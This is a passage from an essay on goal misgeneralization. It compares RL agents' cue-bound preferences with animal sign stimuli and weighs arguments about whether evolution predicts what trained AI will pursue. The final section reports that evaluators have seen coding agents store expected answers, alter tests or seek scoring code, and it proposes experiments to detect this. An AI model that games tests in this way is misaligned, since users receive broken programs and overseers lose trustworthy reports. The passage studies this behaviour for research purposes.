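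To test the idea, the researchers gave 100 agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green one, and the agents split roughly evenly. Those that favoured green over red lines also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as expected if they relied on the green grid. One preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the other, so reliance on a particular grid explains much of the behaviour but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it also used shape.

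"Prefers yellow" therefore described these agents poorly. Delius and Thompson found a similar problem with gull chicks, whose apparent colour preferences depended partly on brightness. In both cases the experimenters varied a feature that people find natural, but the response depended at least partly on something else that varied with it.

Another difficulty is that rare exceptions are easy to miss. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Someone who trained ten agents would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting one like it.

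### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it would pursue. They trained 12 agents in mazes, each to reach an object of one colour (red, blue or black) and one shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that brought no reward, bringing the total to 298.

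The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, whose features included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. They placed each pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

They first tested whether each agent's choices were consistent. Training had rewarded an agent for reaching one object at a time, so it did not have to rank the others consistently. They used each agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, but this figure does not measure how well anyone can predict those preferences from training.

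On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were black too. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which responded much more to red than to diamonds. Langosco's agent had favoured colour, but it had a different network and chose between different objects. So there is probably no general rule about whether agents favour colour or shape.

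The preferences also depended on earlier training. Features of an agent's first goal kept some of their value after the agent learned a second goal without them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

### The value equation

Brown and Young explain these patterns by treating an object's value *V* as the sum of the values of its features. When an agent can reach object A, object B or neither, the probability that it goes to A is

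exp(*V*A) / (exp(*V*A) + exp(*V*B) + 1).

Training raises the goal's value towards a fixed level *M*. If one leaves out the effects that different features can have on each other, each feature of the goal changes by

(*k* / *K*) × (*M* − *V*goal),

where *k* is how readily the network learns that feature, *K* is the sum of *k* over the goal's features, and *V*goal is the goal's value before this stage of training.

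The idea resembles a model of animal conditioning that the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. The simple learning rule for gull chicks dealt with one object at a time, but in the Rescorla–Wagner model the animal compares the reward with the total it expects from all the cues present. It uses the difference to adjust what it expects from each cue, so what it learns about one cue depends on what it already expects from the others.

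In the invented example below, *M* is 4, every feature starts at zero, and shape weighs three times as much as colour. The agent first trains on a red cross and then on a black one.

| Feature | At the start | After the red cross | After the black cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cross | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |

After the first stage, the red cross, which is the goal, is worth 4. A blue cross is worth 3 and a red ring is worth 1. When the agent meets a blue cross and a red ring together, it goes to the cross 84 per cent of the time, to the ring 11 per cent, and to neither 4 per cent.

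When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 3 because of its shape. Its value has to rise by only 1 more unit, and black gets a quarter of that. If the agent had trained on the black cross alone, black would have gained a full unit. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Red keeps its value because it plays no part in the second stage, so the agent would now prefer a red ring to a black one, even though its latest goal was black.

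The full equation lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents and then used only each agent's training history to predict its choices. They identified the favoured object in 87.71 per cent of pairs when they included the option of reaching neither, and in 79.03 per cent when they compared only the two objects. They again excluded near-ties. When they used only the last stage of training, the figures fell to 77.28 and 71.69 per cent.

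The researchers calculated those percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model, which can make a model look better than it is. However, the model's average error hardly grew when they tested it on agents left out of the fitting. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full one, so either order matters little overall or it has effects that the equation misses.

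The experiment covered one kind of network, one training method and one task, with at most two stages. It also used only one random seed for each training history, a serious limitation given how much seeds altered the preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents. Brown and Young reply that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is reasonable for broad patterns, such as the strong effect of crosses, but one agent is not enough to establish what a given training history usually produces.

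### Images that excite a unit more than any photograph

Most of the evidence on exaggeration concerns single units of a network or small groups of them. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe XDream, a method that searches for the image that most excites a chosen unit. An image-generating network produces 20 pictures, and a program records how strongly the unit responds to each. The program then uses the strongest responses to guide the next 20 pictures, and the process runs for 500 rounds.

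One unit in an image-recognition network reached an activation of 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million photographs, and 72.42 for the best generated image. The researchers found such "super stimuli" for the vast majority of the units they tested, in several networks. The image that most activated a unit for loudspeakers had features reminiscent of a loudspeaker but did not show a realistic one. The researchers also report that XDream creates strong stimuli for nerve cells in the visual cortex of macaques.

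Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied a similar search to a model that predicts human brain activity. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted an image in small steps to raise the predicted activity of a brain region that responds to faces. The resulting image had eye-like areas, noses and jaw outlines. Its predicted effect was 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face.

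This is weaker evidence than XDream's, because the comparison used a single photograph and nobody measured a person's brain activity in response to the image. Bladon and Bent add that the model is not treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The search may only have found a pattern that the model handles badly. Both searches also changed many features at once, so, unlike Baerends's work with dummy eggs, they do not show which features the response depends on.

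A unit's strong response to an object does not show that the network pursues that object. An image-recognition network takes no actions, so it cannot seek loudspeakers, and an agent might not move towards an object that strongly excites one of its units. For example, the CoinRun critic gave its highest estimate in front of the wall, but the actor walked straight through. To show that an agent pursues an exaggerated object, a researcher would have to offer the object alongside the ordinary goal and see which one the agent reaches, preferably from different starting points and with obstacles in the way.

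None of the experiments on agents described here offered larger or more intense versions of a goal. Brown and Young offered new colours and shapes, and their equation treats a feature as either present or absent. Enquist and Arak's small networks responded more strongly to extra-long tails, but they only scored pictures and didn't have to reach anything. A suitable experiment would reward an agent for reaching medium-sized crosses but not small ones, and then offer it large ones. Work on peak shift in animals suggests that the agent might prefer a cross larger than the ones it was trained on.

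### Changing what the agent meets in training

The most direct remedy is to separate the cue from the target in some training levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels. But some games need a higher proportion. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in mazes where cheese was usually in one corner. Agents trained on a random mixture of levels kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of them. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough.

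Rare exceptions may have little effect because they hardly change the average score. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 per cent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of a perfect score can leave this habit unchanged.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the agent's highest regret on any level instead of raising its average score. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. The corner-seeking agent's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and the agent misses it. In minimax-regret training, a second program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the program keeps choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner.

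The researchers proved that an agent close enough to this method's ideal will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. Real training only approximates that ideal, but it still helped. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version, which could edit levels and used the best possible score on each, worked in all three of their games even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the cue from the target.

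In practice, researchers rarely know the best possible score on a level. They can use the agent's own best score there instead, but this can hide the mistakes that training should find. If an agent opens one chest and has never opened more, but could open three, its estimated regret is 0 and its true regret is 2. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method that relied on such estimates did worse than ordinary random training.

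The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way to produce those levels. If the cheese is in the corner in every level, a program that only replays levels has no useful ones to replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that editing levels can solve this if the edits sometimes move the cheese away from the corner. If no such levels are available before the agent is deployed, they point to work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

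If an agent has learned to pursue red things, Brown and Young's equation suggests that training it with an unrewarded red distractor could work better than retraining it on a black goal. Their results suggest that retraining on black would leave much of the value of red in place. Suppose an agent is learning to reach a red cross beside a red ring, and at some point in training it reaches the cross half the time, the ring 40 per cent of the time and neither 10 per cent of the time. With the weights of the earlier example, the value of "cross" then rises 15 times as fast as that of "red", instead of 3 times, because trips to the ring lower the value of red. Numbers fitted without distractors predicted the choices of agents trained with them well, but Brown and Young did not test distractors as a remedy. Training of this kind also produces peak shift in pigeons, so anyone who tries it should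 check how the agent responds to exaggerated versions of its goal.

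## How far natural selection resembles gradient training

Natural selection and gradient training both change a system according to its results. Some AI researchers therefore treat animals, and especially people, as evidence of what trained systems will pursue. Others think the two processes differ too much for that.

### The argument from evolution

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described animals as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this idea part of his case that AI is dangerous. An ape eats because it is hungry and mates because it enjoys mating, without working out how either act will affect its number of descendants. Hunger and sexual desire spread because they usually led to surviving young in the places where apes lived.

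People can work out that natural selection favours leaving descendants, but few then make that their aim. Many use contraception and still enjoy sex. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky concluded that even very hard training on an exact, simple criterion does not make a system pursue that criterion in new surroundings. The system may instead pursue something that was correlated with a good score in training.

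Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument more precise terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that do well by some standard. Gradient training searches through settings of a network's weights. If training produces a network that itself searches, for example through possible plans, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Its standard can differ from the training standard, as long as both favour much the same behaviour in the training situations. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the outer optimizer and a person making plans is the mesa-optimizer.

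Selection on results left gull chicks with a response to a cue, which is why a chick may peck at a red shoe, but nothing suggests that the chick searches through plans for reaching red things. Cue-bound responses can therefore arise without mesa-optimization, which requires such a search, and they are no evidence that training will produce mesa-optimizers. The lack of planning also limits how far a misdirected response can go, because a chick can't make a red rod to peck at in the way that people who like sweetness can invent an artificial sweetener.

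### Reward circuits and learned values

A much-discussed objection comes from Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, forecast the "sharp left turn" in 2022 as a point when an AI's abilities would rapidly extend to many new fields, but whatever had kept its goals acceptable would not. Supporters of the forecast cite human history as a precedent.

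Pope attributes that history to the difference in speed between natural selection and learning. Selection changes the genome once a generation, while the brain learns throughout life. A brain that makes two adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion between one step of selection and the next. In most animals, he argues, what an individual learns is lost when it dies. If human culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than the genome does.

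To repeat what natural selection did, a developer would have to run a learner for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to how the next one learns, and start again. Researchers have tried much milder forms of nested training. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation for the inner learning than for the outer, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

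In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a critic objected that many animals learn from their parents without any comparable take-off. Pope replied that these animals already pass on as much as they can, so each generation gets a roughly fixed advantage from its parents and the knowledge does not build up. Another commenter thought that culture might not be the first cause, and that changes in how the brain is organized had to come before it.

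A different part of Pope's essay bears more on what a trained system will want than the dispute over speed does. He argues that people who lived in ancestral surroundings and people who live now are separate training runs, because each person starts afresh and learns from rewards in their own surroundings. Nobody was trained in ancestral surroundings and then moved to modern ones, whereas a developer trains a network and then deploys that same network.

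For example, someone who tries ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants it again has learned to seek exactly what their reward circuits rewarded, so this is not goal misgeneralization. The agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level did misgeneralize, because it ignored what had earned its reward.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this arrangement as a learner and a teacher in one brain. The teaching part rewards things such as food and warmth. A reward for survival or reproduction itself would come too late to shape a young animal's behaviour.

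Ice cream arguably still illustrates a problem for developers. If they too reward something that merely tends to accompany what they want, their system may learn to seek it, and the fault will lie in the reward they chose rather than in how the system generalized. Pope would answer that developers can intervene. They can look at what a system does and change the reward or the data, whereas selection never corrected an individual's learning as it went wrong. This advantage shrinks if the system keeps learning after release, because the developer has then chosen the mechanism that gives out rewards, as selection did, but not each reward.

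Pope argues that once we understand why humans took off and see that the cause doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope replied in a comment that he had two patterns of argument in mind, one that treats the human take-off as evidence for an AI take-off and one that tries to rescue evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development.

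Mowshowitz seems right that one process can still be relevant to another despite a known difference between them. It depends on whether the difference affects what one wants to infer. The number of learning steps in a human lifetime bears directly on the speed of cultural progress, but not on a chick's first peck.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to reconcile the two camps in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, partly by pointing out that they assume different amounts of autonomy and supervision. A person learns for decades under rewards that nobody adjusts. This is very different from how a system learns when its developers check and correct it throughout, but closer to how a system learns on its own for long periods. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

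Language models that reason at length before they answer are less of a step towards such autonomy than they may appear, even though much happens between weight updates. Their reasoning starts from weights that training has already shaped, whereas an animal starts learning with a newborn brain. Training can also respond to the contents of the reasoning, while selection could respond only to how many young an animal left, not to what it saw or thought.

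### Is fitness what selection aims at?

Other critics reject the premise that evolution optimized people for fitness. They say selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

Peppered moths are the usual example. Suppose that dark moths in a sooty town each leave four surviving offspring, pale moths each leave three, and both kinds breed true. If the two start equally common, dark moths make up 88 per cent of the population after seven generations. When the soot clears, pale moths do better and the trend reverses. On this view, selection favoured darkness first and paleness later, so it is misleading to say that it had a single goal throughout.

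Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, has an equation that shows what both sides have in mind. If *z* is the population's average for some trait, then in one generation selection changes it by

Δ*z* = *G* × ∂(ln *W*)/∂*z*,

where *W* is average fitness and *G* is the amount of inherited variation in the trait. This has the same form as a step of gradient training, with *G* in place of the step size *η*. Suppose that *z* is how strongly gull chicks respond to red, that *G* is 0.2, and that one extra unit of response raises fitness by about 10 per cent. The average then rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per generation. Fitness determines the direction of every step, but the slope can change whenever the surroundings do.

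The equation assumes that an individual's success doesn't depend on what its neighbours are like. When it does, selection can lower average fitness. For example, bushes might each produce 100 fruits. A plant that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and produces 120, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and spend energy on wood, so each produces only 80.

Defenders of the comparison answer that some AI training has the same character. In a Go program that plays against copies of itself, a tactic may win early on and stop working once the copies learn to counter it. Training first favours using the tactic and later favours dropping it, but winning clearly decides which tactics survive. The critics reply that a Go program always gets its reward for winning, while selection never gave people anything so direct. It gave them many drives, including separate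 desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, and people still have all of these. Some foraging societies also limited family size long before modern contraception.

Much of this disagreement is about how strong a conclusion the argument has to establish. The weaker conclusion is that a drive can persist after its usual consequences have changed. The stronger one is that a trained system will, by default, depart from its training goal beyond recognition. The persistence of parental love counts against the stronger conclusion but not against the weaker one.

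Whether fitness is a target hardly matters for sign stimuli, because getting fed has always been good for gull chicks.

### Why a newly hatched chick is a better comparison

The objection from separate training runs is convincing for people's tastes because those depend on learning, but it is much weaker for an animal that has not yet learned anything relevant. When an incubator chick first pecks at a red patch, no earlier peck has brought it food. Selection among its ancestors shaped the circuit that makes it peck, and the chick is now responding to an object that those ancestors rarely or never met. This is fairly close to training a network in one set of situations and testing it in another.

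| Case | What selection shaped | What happens before the response | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hatchling's first peck at a red shoe | the response | the chick grows in the egg | a trained network in a new situation |
| A gosling that follows a person | a rule for choosing what to follow | the gosling learns one object | a learning rule that meets unexpected data |
| A person's taste for ice cream | rewards for certain foods | the person eats some | a learner that receives the reward |

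A critic of Pope made a related point about human values. The critic would have expected similar failures if evolution had selected behaviour directly, instead of selecting reward circuits that then shape values. One answer is that direct selection would be a kind of repeated random search, which roughly approximates gradient training, and that how a system generalizes depends mostly on how its adjustable parts produce its behaviour. On this view, direct selection and gradient training are similar processes, which makes the newly hatched chick more relevant to gradient training.

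The chick example therefore supports the limited inference that a process acting only on results can leave a competent animal with a response to a cue, if the cue and target nearly always occurred together. We can't infer from it how often this will happen. Ethologists chose striking cases, and nobody has counted how many unlearned responses would still be directed at the right target in an equally wide range of strange situations. Even in the striking cases, the effect is often mild, as with the chicks that pecked at plain yellow bills as well as red patches.

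The way genes produce behaviour is another reason for caution about the comparison. A bird's genome has roughly a billion letters, which guide the growth of its brain but do not specify the strength of each connection. The brain has to work before the bird has seen anything, and a filter that can grow reliably without examples may have to be simple. Gradient training sets each connection separately, so a network can store a much more detailed picture of its target.

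Some researchers have argued that the genome can't tie a value to an abstract idea such as death, because nobody could predict which cells will come to represent that idea in a particular brain. Others reply that selection doesn't need to locate those cells, because it keeps whatever variants work, however they work. Chicks raised in the dark prefer a hen's head and neck to a jumble of the same feathers, so genes can specify a fairly complex visual preference. But this preference is still for something the chick can see, and it does not amount to an inherited idea of a mother.

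Genes don't have to specify a complicated goal in full, because learning can supply the rest. A gull chick, for example, begins with crude pecks and later learns to recognize its own parents. Someone who wants to train a system to have a complicated goal could learn from cases where this arrangement works and cases where it fails.

### Comparing the processes

Natural selection and gradient training differ in at least six ways that affect how likely a trained system is to pursue a cue instead of its target.

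| | Natural selection | Gradient training | Effect on cue-bound goals in trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes that guide the growth of a brain | the network's weights | less likely |
| Information per step | how many young each animal leaves | a change for every weight | less likely, if cue and target sometimes come apart |
| Choice of situations | nobody chooses | developers or their software choose | more or less likely, depending on the choice |
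| Confusing cases | only those that occur in nature | developers can add them | less likely for confusions they foresee |
| Learning afterwards | most animals continue to learn | weights often stay fixed | more likely to persist |
| Earlier concepts | few or none at the first response | often many, from text | more or less likely |

Each death carries little information about which genes contributed to it. If a chick starves, all its genes are lost together, whether or not they played a part. Gradient training computes a separate adjustment for every weight in the network at each step. The contrast is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a whole game may bring a single reward and the training program has to estimate which moves contributed to it.

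Small advantages are also lost more easily in a population of animals than in gradient training. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than about 1 divided by twice the number of breeding animals. Among 1,000 animals, that is 0.05 per cent. A better detector that improved fitness by less than this would spread mostly by chance, if it spread at all. Gradient training can make use of rarer exceptions, though it may stop before it does.

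Artificial training can cover a much narrower range of situations than life in a gull colony. A colony exposes chicks to changing light, weather, movement and neighbours, whereas a game designer may put every coin at the right-hand end of a level without noticing. But the designer can correct this in an afternoon by moving some coins.

Deliberately adding confusing cases is probably developers' largest advantage. But they have to score those cases correctly, which is easy with coins and hard with advice that sounds helpful but isn't. Developers also give up some of this control when they train systems on material that other AI systems have written or selected. Pope, who is generally optimistic, considers such loops riskier because they could lead a system away from values that people find acceptable.

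Animals have an advantage over networks with fixed weights because they keep learning during their lives. A chick that gets nothing from a shoe soon ignores it, but a network with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake unless it can adapt to what it has just seen, as language models can within a conversation. Continued learning would help such a system only if it received information about the outcomes of its mistakes. This learning could also give the system new cues to pursue, just as a gosling that meets a person first learns to follow people.

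Concepts learned before training on a task matter most for language models, which first learn from enormous amounts of text. Pope expects that rewarding an action in some circumstances mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. This is plausible, but the result depends on what the system treats as similar. A hatchling may treat a shoe like a bill because both are red. A system that already distinguishes shoes from bills can generalize better if it uses that distinction.

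A model that can detect a feature may not use it. In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on examples that fitted both a superficial rule, such as one about word order, and a grammatical one. Versions pretrained on relatively little text could already detect the grammatical feature but tended to follow the superficial rule. Only the version pretrained on the most text, roughly 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule with any regularity. The other versions resembled Tinbergen's graylings, which could see colour but ignored it when they chased females. More pretraining made the models better at detecting the grammatical feature and more likely to rely on it, but the second change took far more text.

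Text also gives a model concepts that its developers would prefer it not to pursue. A model trained on text about software tests and examiners can represent "what the examiner will accept" as readily as "what the user needs", whereas a naive chick has no such alternative concept.

### Agents that pursue a score

Suppose a language-model agent writes programs and gets a point whenever one passes some automatic tests. In training, programs that pass usually work properly. The agent might learn to write programs that work, or to do whatever makes the tests pass, such as storing the expected answers. Evaluators have seen agents do things like this, as well as alter tests or look for the code that scores them. One might compare such an agent to a chick pecking at a red shoe, with the score as its cue.

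The comparison is weak because the score was the reward in training, or what the reward depended on, rather than something that accompanied it. An agent that seeks the score resembles the person eating ice cream more than the agent running past the coin. The fault lies in the score, which accepted bad programs.

An agent's search for the scoring code also looks the same whichever aim is behind it. The agent may want the points, or it may want to find out what an unclear instruction requires, as a student might read a marking scheme before writing an essay. It may also just be continuing a kind of investigation that often helped in training.

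A stable goal should also persist when the wording of the task changes. Language models can change their behavior when only the prompt changes, as Gopher did when ten example dialogues led it to ask a pointless question. An agent that tampers with a test when told to get the highest possible score might leave the test alone when told to write a program for a hospital. A thousand copies of one model behaving the same way are evidence about only one trained system, just as a thousand trials with one gull would be evidence about only that gull.

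An experimenter could get better evidence by making the score worthless, for example by credibly telling the agent that nobody will record it and that a person will use the program tomorrow. An agent that wants working programs should then use the tests only as a guide, one that wants the score might lose interest in the task, and one that tampers out of habit would keep tampering. The experimenter should also include cases where the honest solution fails because the test is wrong, use kinds of graders the agent has never encountered, and repeat everything with models from separate training runs. If an agent gave up working programs for a passing mark across all these changes, and found new ways to get the mark when the old ones failed, that would be good evidence that it pursues the score.
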